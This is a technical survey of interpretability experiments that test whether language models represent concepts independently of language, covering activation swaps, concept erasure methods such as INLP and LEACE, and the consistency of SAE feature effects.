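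Both teams studied nouns, and Dumas and colleagues mostly used nouns for things that can be drawn. They give "Waldeinsamkeit", the German word for the feeling of being alone in the woods, as an example of the kind of concept they did not test. But they did vary the task by inserting averaged states from translation prompts into a prompt for a definition. Llama 2 7B then defined the concept about as well as when the prompt contained the word itself. This is some evidence that the state for a noun can be swapped between tasks as well as languages.

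### Swapping operation, word and language in Claude

In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers published attribution graphs of Claude giving the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. These graphs estimate how strongly each feature influences other features and the output. Of the 27 features in the groups the researchers considered multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three simplified graphs. Counting shared active features would therefore overstate how much of the influential computation the languages share.

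Most of the language-specific features either tracked which language the prompt was in, for instance by responding to a French opening quotation mark, or turned the concept of largeness into a particular word. The researchers then replaced one part of the computation at a time.

| Part replaced | Features inserted | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Operation, in the middle layers | "Synonym" features from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
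| Word, in the early layers | Heat features from an English prompt about "hot" | An opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| Language, in the first few layers | Features that detect another language | The opposite of "small" in that other language |

These swaps pass the more demanding test, because features taken from English changed the French and Chinese answers in the predicted way without changing the language of those answers. They also show why similarity is a poor guide, since the vectors that determine when the synonym features fire all have positive inner products with those for the antonym features, although the two groups have opposite functions.

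However, the operation swap worked only when the synonym features were much stronger than normal. The researchers inserted them at six times their strength in the original prompt, and the answer changed at about four times. This threshold was similar in all three languages, which suggests that the model uses the features in the same way in each. But strict interchangeability would require the swap to work at normal strength. The demonstration also covers only one relation and two adjectives.

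Anthropic's researchers conclude that the representation is multilingual, with English as the default output. The multilingual features for "say large" often act more directly on the English word than on its French or Chinese counterparts, which depend more on intermediate features such as "say large in Chinese". English quotation marks promote the English word indirectly, by suppressing features that would otherwise hold it back and promote the foreign words.

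This default might reflect the training data. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained a small 12-layer model on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English. Features were still most evenly active across languages in the middle, around layers 5 and 6. Shared features can therefore form without English, though they may require depth, since the pattern was missing from the 4-layer models. Even in the deeper models, the circuits for predicting determiners such as "the" stayed largely specific to one language, which makes sense because the form of these words depends on each language's grammar. Most of this evidence comes from recorded activity. The paper's swaps targeted language features in the final layers, where replacing one language's features with another's changed the output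 language.

### When language and content enter

Dumas and colleagues found that the output language enters the last token's state before the concept does. Qian and Scherrer (2026) extended the analysis to whole sentences in *Language Defaults Before Content*. They looked for sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another, for instance well into English from Hindi but badly from Kashmiri. They then copied the last token's state from the successful run into the failing one.

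Such a swap could help by supplying the sentence's content or only by making the model write in English. So they also used donors that contained no information about the sentence: the state from an unrelated sentence, the average state of all successful runs, and the average difference between the states of successful and failing runs, which they added to the existing state. An effect that every donor produces cannot depend on the sentence's content.

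In Gemma 3 4B, when the successful run had English as its target, the effect of the swap rose sharply between layers 15 and 16. At layer 15, the swap raised similarity to the English reference translation, on a scale of 0 to 100, by 8.0 points with the right sentence as donor and by 7.8 with an unrelated one. At layer 16, both donors raised it by 28.5 points. The swap switched the output to English, and the donor's content made no difference. The two donors' effects diverged at layer 17. When both runs already had the same target language, the right sentence raised the score by 1.8 points and an unrelated one lowered it by 2.4.

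Specific languages other than English mostly took over even later, if at all. Swapping Chinese for Khmer as the target language succeeded in up to 44% of cases, compared with 12% for swapping Swedish for Norwegian Nynorsk and 8% for swapping Russian for Ukrainian. The three swaps ranked in the same order in two other models.

| Layer at which the swap takes effect | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
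|---|---|---|---|
| English as default | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Choice between closely related languages | 24 | 28 | 24 |

The last row is the least certain because so few of those swaps worked. In Llama, the right donor also had a slight advantage at the layer where English took over, so the stages are less distinct in that model. This order seems to conflict with the order Dumas and colleagues found, since they could switch the output to Italian before the concept arrived. The two results may be compatible, because in Gemma, well-resourced languages in Latin script switched about as early as English, and Italian may behave like them.

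Qian and Scherrer's content swaps are weaker evidence than the noun experiments for a language-independent concept. They judged the result in the donor's target language, so the state may have carried the beginning of an English sentence instead of its meaning. They also used multiple-choice reading questions, where accuracy with the right donor rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. But the answer to these questions is a letter, so a state that encoded only "write B" would work in any language.

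The same experiments show that SAE features can describe a difference between languages without controlling the output language. In Gemma, swapping or shifting the whole state put 76% to 97% of outputs into English, while changing selected SAE features put only 0% to 5% into English. For closely related languages, a few dozen SAE features accounted for more than 90% of the direction between the two, yet changing the selected features at the last token did not switch the output. Other token positions, which these swaps did not change, may determine which of the two languages the model outputs.

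Other evidence suggests that a model can represent the output language compactly. In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026), the prompts are word pairs such as "water" and "eau", with no language named. Replacing a small subspace at layer 30 switched the answer to the other language in about two thirds of cases, while replacing everything outside that subspace never did.

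A swap meant to change only Spanish into Portuguese may also disturb related languages. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) estimated a direction for each of the 28 pairings of eight Germanic and Romance languages, in the space from which three models produce their output tokens. After correcting for correlations between dimensions, they found that directions for pairs with no language in common were nearly perpendicular, though they note that this correction can make unrelated directions look perpendicular in any high-dimensional space. The exceptions are more informative because they followed how closely the languages are related. Adding a language direction shifted the odds of individual tokens but gave little control over the generated text, so finding a clear direction does not guarantee that adding it will change the language of the text.

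### Similar features that resist swapping

Math problems are a harder case than nouns because the model has to compute something between reading and answering. In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) gave school math problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese to five models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. For each model, they kept only the problems it solved in all six languages, which left 60 to 202 problems, and recorded its activations as it reread its own solutions.

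For each layer they trained an ordinary SAE and a "geometry-invariant" one. The second has an extra term in its training loss that rewards similar features for the same problem. For an activation $i$, the term is

$$-\log \frac{\sum_{j \in P_i} e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is ten times the cosine between the features of activations $i$ and $j$, and $P_i$ contains the other activations from the same problem, in any language and at any position. The term is small when activations from one problem resemble each other more than they resemble those from other problems.

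To test whether the features are interchangeable, Bogdanov and Huang took the features that were active in both languages and replaced their values in one language with their values in the other. They left the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part the SAE doesn't capture. They then measured how much the next-token probabilities changed at the end of the solution and divided that by the number of features swapped. If the new training had made features more interchangeable, this figure should have fallen.

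| Model | Features shared under the ordinary SAE | Average gain in CKA from the new training | Layers where swaps became less disruptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 11–62% | 0.19 | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 13–51% | 0.23 | 14 of 14 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4–6% | 0.57 | 7 of 17 |
| Phi-3 mini | 1–17% | 0.24 | 7 of 20 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87–96% | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |

Similarity rose at nearly every layer, but swaps became less disruptive at only 39 of 78 layers. Llama had the largest gain in similarity, but its swap results were mixed. With the original SAE, nearly all of Gemma's active features were shared between languages, yet swapping their values changed the most likely next token in 18% to 63% of cases, depending on the layer. With the new SAE, this rose to between 28% and 77%. A feature can be active in both languages even if its value in one does not suit the other.

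The training changed only the SAE, so higher similarity means that the new dictionary describes the languages in more similar terms. The model's later layers may not follow that description. The same problem applies to any method that selects or trains features for invariance and then treats their invariance as a discovery about the model.

These failures do not prove that the models reason separately in each language. The two solutions are different texts, and Bogdanov and Huang aligned them only by counting tokens back from the end, so a swap may combine different steps of the argument. Swapping between two different solutions in the same language might be just as disruptive. The study's same-language control does not test this, because it swaps a solution with itself, which changes nothing. The results for Llama and Phi also depend on whether the activations are rescaled before swapping.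 When the researchers rescaled them, the conclusion reversed at three of the four layers they checked in these models, but not at either Qwen layer.

Even the successful swaps give little evidence about arithmetic. In Qwen3 4B at layer 29, swapping in values from the same problem was only somewhat less disruptive than swapping in values from a different one (0.0088 against 0.0114 per feature). The features most consistently shared across languages responded to things like the full stop after the final answer, or the verb in "the answer is". They are multilingual, but they track the layout of a solution more than its mathematics.

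### From single words to reasoning

An intervention can also improve a model's answers without showing that its reasoning is independent of language. Removing language-related directions from the middle layers and strengthening them again near the output can improve multilingual reasoning. However, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that switching the worked examples and the answer cue to English or Chinese reproduces the effect. The gain therefore seems to come from making the model reason in a language it handles better.

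Questions that combine two facts offer more direct evidence. To name the capital of tennis player Rod Laver's country, a model has to get from Laver to Australia and from Australia to Canberra. *Bridge Routing Heads* (Kim, Choe and colleagues, 2026) studied such questions in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, using only cases where the model knew both facts separately. It found some attention heads that carry the intermediate fact to the answer in all five languages and others that do so mainly in one.

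Both the general and the language-specific heads contribute to the right answer. Replacing the output of the general heads with its average raised the negative log-probability of the right answer by 0.84 to 2.07, compared with at most 0.053 for random heads. Doing the same to the language-specific heads raised it by 0.08 to 0.33 in Llama 3.1 70B and by 0.50 to 0.93 in Qwen 2.5 72B. For Chinese questions in Qwen, their effect was almost as large as that of the general heads. Where a model had answered correctly in English but not in another language, doubling the output of the general heads corrected 37% to 52% of the errors in Llama and 12% to 35% in Qwen. Doubling the output of random heads corrected on average about 10% in Llama and 5% in Qwen.

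So models use some of the same machinery to answer two-step questions in several languages, and how much is shared depends on the model. All the prompts kept the starting name in English, which could make the languages look more alike, but Kim and colleagues report that translating the names made little difference.

The causal evidence for a language-independent representation is good for common nouns in the middle layers of many models, and promising for a simple relation such as "opposite" in one model. It is much weaker for rare words, grammatical words and reasoning. Doubling a head's output shows that the head is useful in several languages, but not that the states it carries are interchangeable. A test closer to the noun experiments would insert the internal state for "Japan" from an English question into a Korean question whose intermediate step is "Australia", and check whether the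 model answers "Tokyo" in Korean.

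## Erasing features shared across rewrites

Swaps show that a model can use a state shared by several languages, but not that it must, because it may have another way to reach the same answer. To test whether the model needs a shared feature, researchers remove that feature and check what goes wrong.

Let $D_T(r)$ be the rise in the model's average loss on a task $T$ when a researcher removes the feature while the model processes texts rewritten by $r$. The feature is necessary for the task, over a set of rewrites $R$, if

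$$D_T(r) \gg 0 \ \text{ for every } r \in R, \qquad D_U(r) \approx 0 \ \text{ for unrelated tasks } U$$

The invariance criterion predicts the first condition. If a model uses one feature for the plural to choose between "was" and "were", removing that feature should also make it worse at choosing between the French "était" and "étaient". The second condition rules out interventions that simply break the model.

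### How erasure works

The older method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), uses a series of probes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, apply it as follows.

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations.
2. Remove the probe's direction $w$ from every activation: $h \leftarrow h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$. The probe now gives every text the same score.
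3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until a new probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common label.

*LEACE* (2023) introduced a method of the same name, short for least-squares concept erasure, that needs only one step:

$$r(h) = h - W^{+} P\, W (h - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation. The matrix $W$ rescales the centered activations so that they vary equally in all directions, and $W^{+}$ undoes this. $P$ keeps only the directions that correlate with the concept after rescaling. The formula finds the part of the activation that correlates with the concept, converts it back to the original scale, and subtracts it.

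After this edit, every class has the same average activation. The paper proves that the class averages are equal exactly when no linear classifier has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, under any convex loss, such as the one used in logistic regression. Equal averages imply this because, by Jensen's inequality, a linear classifier's expected loss on a class is at least its loss at that class's average activation. The classifier gives the same output at every class's average, so always guessing that output does at least as well. Of all edits that equalize the averages using a linear map plus a constant, LEACE moves the activations the least in average squared distance.

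Researchers can also ablate chosen SAE features by subtracting $\sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i$ over those features from the activation $h$. This leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part the SAE does not capture. It lets researchers remove exactly the features that passed an invariance test, but it does not guarantee that the concept is erased, since other features may still encode it.

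### An example in two dimensions

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 if the subject of the sentence is plural and −1 if it is singular, and the second encodes the same information for the noun nearest the verb. "The boy with the keys" gives (−1, 1). Suppose also that each noun is plural half the time and that the two coordinates match in 75% of texts. A researcher wants to erase the subject's grammatical number from the activation.

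| Subject | Nearest noun | Share of texts | Before | After LEACE | After INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plural | plural | 37.5% | (1, 1) | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0) |
| plural | singular | 12.5% | (1, −1) | (0, −1.5) | (0, 0) |
| singular | plural | 12.5% | (−1, 1) | (0, 1.5) | (0, 0) |
| singular | singular | 37.5% | (−1, −1) | (0, −0.5) | (0, 0) |

The average activation is (1, 0.5) for plural subjects and (−1, −0.5) for singular ones. LEACE subtracts (1, 0.5) times the subject's value (1 for plural, −1 for singular), which brings both averages to (0, 0). An orthogonal projection along the line between the two averages would also make them equal, but it would move the activations farther, with an average squared distance of 1.4 instead of 1.25.

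INLP does worse here. If its first probe uses only the first number, the activations become (0, 1) and (0, −1). A second probe can still predict the subject from the nearest noun with 75% accuracy, so INLP also removes the second number and nothing remains.

Even the gentler edit can change the input to a model that never used the subject. If a model uses only the second number, the edit shifts its input by 0.5 on every text. Any method with the same guarantee must change that number, because its averages for the two subjects, 0.5 and −0.5, would otherwise let a linear classifier predict the subject.

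The edit also leaves the subject's number recoverable. The four remaining values are all different, and 0.5 and −1.5 occur only with plural subjects, so a nonlinear function, such as a later layer, could distinguish singular from plural every time. Even a threshold at zero is right in 75% of cases. Logistic regression would not find that threshold, because the guarantee covers convex losses, but the guarantee does not extend to accuracy, which is not a convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that it does not cover AUROC either, which in this example is 0.56 instead of 0.5.

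### Amnesic probing

Klein used erasure to get cleaner probes. Elazar and colleagues used it for what they call amnesic probing, in which they put the erased activation back into the model and observed its output. Their model was BERT, an older language model trained to fill in hidden words. In the main experiment, BERT received the text with no words hidden and reproduced each word from the final layer with 94% accuracy. The researchers then erased six grammatical properties, one at a time.

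| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76% | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 90% | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Type of name | 94% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% | 22 | 94% | 94% |

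Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between how accurately a probe could read a property and how much its removal mattered. But removing 738 random directions from BERT's 768 dimensions also destroys nearly all of its performance, so most of the damage in the first row has nothing to do with grammatical relations. Subtracting the random damage raises the rank correlation from about zero to about 0.6, though six properties are too few to make either figure reliable.

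The individual rows are better evidence. A probe predicts whether a word starts a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer, but erasing that information from the final layer did not hurt performance. Coarse part of speech is only slightly more decodable, yet erasing it lowered performance by 32 points, compared with 4 for erasing random directions.

The choice of erasure method affects where a model appears to use a feature. *LEACE* repeats the part-of-speech experiment on BERT, one layer at a time. Twenty rounds of INLP erased 360 dimensions and still left the part of speech partly readable, while LEACE removed it by erasing only 17. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, whereas the damage from LEACE was mild until layer 8 and greatest at layer 11.

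### When removal does no damage

A model can use a feature even if removing that feature doesn't change the model's answer. In the simplest case, another feature serves as a backup. If two features can each make the model write "were", ablating only one doesn't change the answer, and a researcher would have to ablate both to see an effect.

The model may also rebuild an erased feature in later layers. Elazar and colleagues erased the coarse part of speech from one layer of BERT and then trained probes on the layers after it. When BERT could see all the words, erasure in one of the first seven layers lowered the probes' accuracy by only 6 to 13 points, while erasure in later layers lowered it by 17 to 46 points. When BERT had to predict hidden words, erasure did more damage in early layers than in later ones, and after erasure at the second layer, later probes were only 33% to 42% accurate.

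Several things could explain the recovery, and the experiments do not distinguish between them. If a later layer still has the information that the word is "dog", it can recompute that the word is a noun. The erasure was only linear, so a nonlinear copy of the part-of-speech information may have survived, as in the two-dimensional example. The erasure also skipped BERT's special marker tokens, which might have carried some of the information past the edit.

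A third possibility is that the model has already finished using the information. Elazar and colleagues suggest this for phrase boundaries. In the hidden-word setting, erasing them from the middle layers hurt performance somewhat more than erasing them elsewhere, so the model may have finished using them before the final layer.

*LEACE* erases the concept at every layer to keep later layers from rebuilding it, a procedure it calls concept scrubbing. It fits an edit for the first layer, runs the edited activations through to the second, fits a new edit there, and repeats this for each remaining layer. The edits can't all be fitted on the unedited model, because each one changes what the later layers receive. The table gives the loss in bits per byte of text, so higher is worse.

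| Condition | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Random directions removed | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Part of speech removed with LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.25 | 3.20 |
| Part of speech removed with SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.44 | 4.69 |

These results concern the models' own predictions and are strong evidence that removing linear part-of-speech information matters, but the size of the effect is harder to determine. Spectral attribute removal (SAL), an earlier method that can give the same guarantee but does not adjust for correlations between features, did far more damage. *LEACE* attributes the difference to collateral harm and notes that using SAL alone would have led to an overestimate of the effect.

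### When removal does damage

LEACE probably overestimates the effect too. In three of the four Pythia models, the scrubbed model did worse than a baseline that uses only token frequencies, with a loss of 2.79 to 3.57 bits compared with 2.66 for the baseline. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still be able to use token frequencies. The edits seem to have produced activations that the later layers could not handle.

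Damage may also come from information that correlates with the concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe can rely on correlated features even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Their proof uses a probe that separates the classes with the widest possible gap. Giving some weight to a correlated feature widens the gap if that feature helps separate the texts closest to the boundary. INLP then removes a direction that mixes the concept with the correlated feature.

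To see what this does in practice, they trained classifiers that did not use the concept, so a perfect erasure would not have lowered their accuracy. One classifier detected whether a sentence contained a number word such as "fifteen", and the concept to erase was sentence length. INLP eventually reduced this classifier's accuracy to chance. It did the same to a classifier that detected contradictions when the concept was the presence of words like "never", unless contradictions and those words were uncorrelated in the data.

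Stopping INLP early did not help. In the version where number words and sentence length went together in 80% of cases, the classifier's accuracy began to fall at about the seventh round. By then, changing only the length of a sentence moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, although length had not affected the original classifier's predictions. Anyone relying on an amnesic test would have concluded that all these classifiers used the concept.

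Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured both kinds of failure on BERT in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* They used the two properties from the example above, the number of the subject and of the nearest noun, and trained separate probes to check each intervention. Completeness is how closely the checking probe's output for the subject's number matches the intended result, which for erasure is complete uncertainty. Selectivity is how little the output for the nearest noun's number changes. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

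At the final layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. AlterRep, which uses the same series of probes but pushes each activation to the opposite value, scored 1.00 and 0.72. BERT normally chooses the correct verb form 98.6% of the time, but AlterRep made it choose the wrong one almost every time. This is much clearer evidence that BERT uses the subject's number than INLP's erasure provided. AlterRep's advantage holds only for the last three layers, and nonlinear methods of changing the value did better in earlier layers.

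Canby and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the edited activations could correspond to a real sentence. Changing "boy" to "boys" yields an ordinary sentence, but no English sentence has a subject with no number. The checking probes were trained only on ordinary activations, so their output on erased ones may be unreliable, and INLP's completeness may be higher than 0.33. The rest of the model has never processed erased activations either, so its output on them may also be unreliable.

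### Controls

The usual control, removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions, is weak in a wide model. In LLaMA 7B, which has 4,096 dimensions, a random 17-dimensional subspace holds on average about 0.4% of the variation in the activations, and the directions that carry part of speech surely hold more. A fairer control would also move the activations as far as the erasure does.

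Erasing a property can also remove information correlated with it, and a comparison with erasing random directions cannot detect this damage. To test for it, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the erased property back as an extra input and retrained the output layer. Restoring the coarse part of speech raised accuracy from 62% to 97%, but with grammatical relations restored it reached only 74%, so INLP had removed more than those relations. This test can understate the damage because the retrained weights can use information that the original ones did not. A simpler test is to check unrelated tasks. For example, an edit that removes the plural should not change the model's choice of tense.

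The most important control for claims about invariance is to fit the erasure on some rewrites and test it on others. If researchers fit it separately in English and French and the answers get worse in both, the model could still have two unrelated features. If they fit it only in English and the French answers also get worse, by more than the other controls explain, the model probably relies on something shared between the two languages.

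### Multilingual features for grammar

The largest study to ablate features because they were multilingual is *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, by Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues. They compared Llama-3-8B, trained on text that was over 90% English, with Aya-23-8B, designed for 23 languages. They took sentences in all 23 languages, annotated by linguists for properties such as number, gender and tense, and trained a probe at layer 16 for each combination of property and language. They also trained an SAE on the same layer, mostly with English text.

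They then estimated how much each SAE feature influenced each probe by multiplying the slope of the probe's score with respect to the feature by the feature's change between two inputs. For every probe they kept the 32 most influential features, and they called a feature multilingual if it was among the 32 for at least two languages. Up to half of the features for a property were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it.

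Ablating all the multilingual features reduced the average performance of Llama's probes to 61%, which the paper describes as near chance. Ablating only the most multilingual quarter of these features reduced it to 64%, so a small set of widely shared features accounted for nearly all of the effect.

This result concerns only the probes. Brinkmann and colleagues selected the features for their influence on the probes, so ablating them was almost certain to harm the probes' performance. The result does show that probes for different languages draw much of their information from the same features. Selecting the features in some languages and ablating them in others would have been a stricter test. The ablation was also not perfectly selective, since the multilingual features for a pair of grammatical values overlapped by 14% on average, and by 41% for "singular" and "masculine".

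In a second experiment, the researchers had the model translate between English, French, German and Turkish while they held one multilingual feature at a multiple of its highest recorded value. They aimed to change the model's output, for example from present to past tense or from singular to plural. To check whether this worked, they fed the translations back into the model without any edit and looked at whether the probe's label had changed.

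Editing one feature was often enough to change the intended grammatical property, though for some properties it often failed. Other properties rarely changed, but the researchers had to tune the strength of the edits for each property and language, and some outputs degenerated. Because they forced a feature to an extreme value, the experiment shows that the feature can control grammar in several languages, but not whether the model needs it. They also report anecdotally that some features with a strong effect on the probe had no similar effect on the model's text.

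### Erasing in one language and testing in another

Gonen, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022) held out whole languages in the way described above in *Analyzing Gender Representation in Multilingual Models*. They used short biographies in English, French and Spanish, and averaged the final-layer activations of a multilingual version of BERT over each text. Probes for the person's gender transferred well between languages. A probe trained on French biographies identified gender correctly in 98.1% of the English ones, compared with 99.3% for a probe trained on English.

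They then ran 100 rounds of INLP in one language, applied the resulting projection to all three languages, and measured how well gender could still be predicted.

| Language of the test | Before erasure | Erasure fitted on English | Fitted on French | Fitted on Spanish | Always guessing "male" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.3% | 53.7% | 97.6% | 98.1% | 53.7% |
| French | 97.8% | 95.1% | 71.4% | 94.9% | 71.5% |
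| Spanish | 85.7% | 82.8% | 82.6% | 72.5% | 72.6% |

Erasing the gender directions found in one language worked completely in that language but hardly at all in the others. Gonen and colleagues conclude that a few dominant gender directions are similar across languages, and that each language also has its own. A probe transfers because it needs only one good direction, but erasing gender in another language requires removing that language's own directions too.

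This result is awkward for the invariance criterion. The shared directions would easily pass a translation test, yet a classifier can do nearly as well without the directions found in another language. The experiment measured only classifiers, so it cannot show whether the model relies on the shared directions or the language-specific ones.

*Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure* (Shao, Ziser and colleagues, 2025) studied a practical version of the problem, in which classifiers tend to recognize people's professions more reliably for one gender than the other. With multilingual BERT, erasing gender using English text reduced this gap from 27.6 to 23.1 points in German, but only from 22.8 to 22.0 in French. With Llama-3.1-8B, it changed the German and French gaps by 0.2 points or less. The Llama result gives little evidence about transfer between languages, because the English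 gap also barely changed, from 13.7 to 13.0.

Pooling the languages before fitting the erasure can fail. For a property with two values, the pooled data yield a single direction, which may not match the right one for any particular language. In the extreme case, the male and female averages differ in opposite directions in English and French. The pooled averages are then the same, so LEACE would remove nothing, and gender would stay perfectly readable in each language. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* draws a similar distinction between erasing a concept over a whole dataset and erasing it within each task label.

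Shao and colleagues therefore erase in several rounds, first using all the languages together and then smaller groups and single languages. They report that this reduces bias more than erasure based on one language, even for a language left out of the fit, if the fit includes similar languages. If so, researchers can detect some of what the languages share only by combining several of them. These results, too, are about classifiers trained on the models' activations.

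### Removing a feature from the text

Researchers can rewrite the text so that the feature no longer applies, instead of editing activations. This is the reverse of a meaning-preserving rewrite, since it changes the target feature and keeps everything else. It also avoids activations that no text could produce, because the model processes an ordinary text.

In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewriting a text to remove a feature has the same effect as zeroing the feature. Their detectors add up weighted SAE features of Gemma 2 2B to decide whether a person or an AI wrote a text. One feature, for example, responds to the word "thorough", which is common in AI-written peer reviews. For each feature active on a text, the researchers gave a language model the feature's description and asked it to rewrite the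 text without that feature. They then compared the change in the detector's score with the change that zeroing the feature should produce.

| Texts | Rank correlation between the two effects | Features with effects in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 0.69–0.81 | 89–99% |
| Texts on any subject | 0.36–0.62 | 60–81% |

The agreement is good for peer reviews and modest for other texts. Part of the disagreement arises because the rewrites were not very selective. In one of the open-domain setups, the features that should have stayed the same changed almost as much as the target (0.22 compared with 0.25 on a normalized scale). Vague or wrong feature descriptions probably explain some of the disagreement too, since agreement was closer for features whose descriptions predicted their activity well.

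Erasing a feature was easier for Dugan and colleagues than it is inside a language model. Their detector is a weighted sum, so zeroing a feature changes the score by exactly that feature's contribution, and no later layer can rebuild the feature or compensate for its loss.

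## Steering and the consistency of a feature's effects

A language model's later layers process a change to a feature together with the rest of the prompt, so the same change can affect the output differently in different prompts. The invariance criterion concerns only when a feature is active, so it does not cover this variation.

A feature has invariant activation if it is active in every phrasing of a concept. It has effect consistency if altering it changes the output in the same way in every phrasing. To measure effect consistency, researchers can remove a feature in $n$ contexts and record the change in the logits, the scores that the model converts into next-token probabilities. If $\Delta_i$ is the change in context $i$, the average cosine over all pairs of contexts is

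$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_k)$$

A value of 1 means that every removal pushes the logits in the same direction. A value near 0 can mean that the effects are unrelated or that opposite effects cancel out.

A feature that helps a model copy words from earlier in the prompt can have invariant activation but inconsistent effects. It may be active whenever the model copies, but removing it lowers the logit of "apple" in one prompt and of "car" in another.

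Some features may also have a consistent effect without responding to a single topic. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John" in prompts about two unrelated facts: who wrote the fourth Gospel, and the name of the password cracker John the Ripper. An automated description of the texts that activate this neuron does not mention John. Two prompts are too few to show that the effect is consistent in general, but a search for features that respond to one topic would probably miss this neuron.

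### Removing one feature in many contexts

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured effect consistency for thousands of SAE features in Gemma-2-2B. They used three types of SAE, each with about 65,000 features, on the residual stream after layer 12.

They compared features tied to facts with features tied to operations. To find fact features, they searched for features they could use to change the country the model gives for a city (for example, from France to Japan for Paris) while preserving other facts, such as the city's language. To find operation features, they used four tasks whose answers depend on the prompt: copying from a random sequence of words, looking up a label, completing made-up rules such as "Every storpist is a stopin", and translating words. An operation feature had to be active at the last token in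 at least 90% of a task's examples.

The operation features affect the model's answers. Accuracy started at 100% because the test used only examples that the model answered correctly. Removing all of a task's selected features lowered accuracy to between 18% and 96%, depending on the task and SAE. Removing the same number of other features with similar activity left it at 92% to 99% on average.

To measure the effect of a single feature, Hoang and colleagues proceeded as follows.

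1. Encode an activation with the SAE and decode it again.
2. Decode it a second time with the feature set to zero.
3. Run both versions through the rest of the model and subtract the resulting logits.
4. Repeat this in up to 64 contexts where the feature is active, and compare the directions of the changes.

Both versions contain the same SAE reconstruction error, so the comparison isolates the feature. Removing a feature always changes the activation along its dictionary direction $d_j$, so any variation in the direction of the output change comes from later layers.

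A feature counts as having a single direction if $C$ is at least 0.80. Otherwise the method checks for other patterns, such as effects that lie along one line with opposite signs, form a few clusters, or fit into a space of a few dimensions.

| Features | Type of SAE | Number analyzed | Single direction | Few dimensions | Diffuse or undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | ReLU | 135 | 0 | 1 (0.7%) | 134 (99.3%) |
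| Operations | TopK | 50 | 1 (2.0%) | 1 (2.0%) | 48 (96.0%) |
| Operations | Matryoshka | 54 | 2 (3.7%) | 1 (1.9%) | 51 (94.4%) |
| Facts | ReLU | 7,715 | 5 (0.1%) | 1,078 (14.0%) | 6,620 (85.8%) |
| Facts | TopK | 1,167 | 14 (1.2%) | 424 (36.3%) | 718 (61.5%) |
| Facts | Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 (0.3%) | 530 (30.3%) | 1,211 (69.2%) |

Only 3 of the 239 operation features and 25 of the 10,632 fact features had a single consistent direction. (The 239 include repeats, because some features were selected for several tasks.) The effects of fact features fit into a few dimensions much more often than those of operation features.

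This difference may partly reflect how many contexts each feature had. A fact feature needed only eight contexts, and under the study's thresholds eight effects would count as low-dimensional even if they were all perpendicular to one another. Operation features are active in nearly every example, so this probably did not affect them. The search for fact features was also broad, selecting 12,900 features in the ReLU SAE, a fifth of the dictionary. Many of these may have little to do with countries.

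The threshold for a single direction is strict, too. Suppose that removing a feature always changes the logits by the same vector of length $s$, plus a part of length $m$ that is perpendicular to this vector and to the corresponding part in every other context. The average cosine is then

$$C = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + m^2}$$

If the shared and context-specific parts are equally long, $C$ is 0.5, even though the shared effect is the same every time. $C$ reaches 0.80 only if the context-specific part is at most half as long as the shared one. The measure also ignores how likely each token is, so changes to words the model would never output can make a feature look inconsistent. A feature could therefore reliably make "France" less likely and still fail. Hoang and colleagues' results show that removing a feature rarely has a nearly fixed effect on all the logits, but it may still affect the answer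 reliably.

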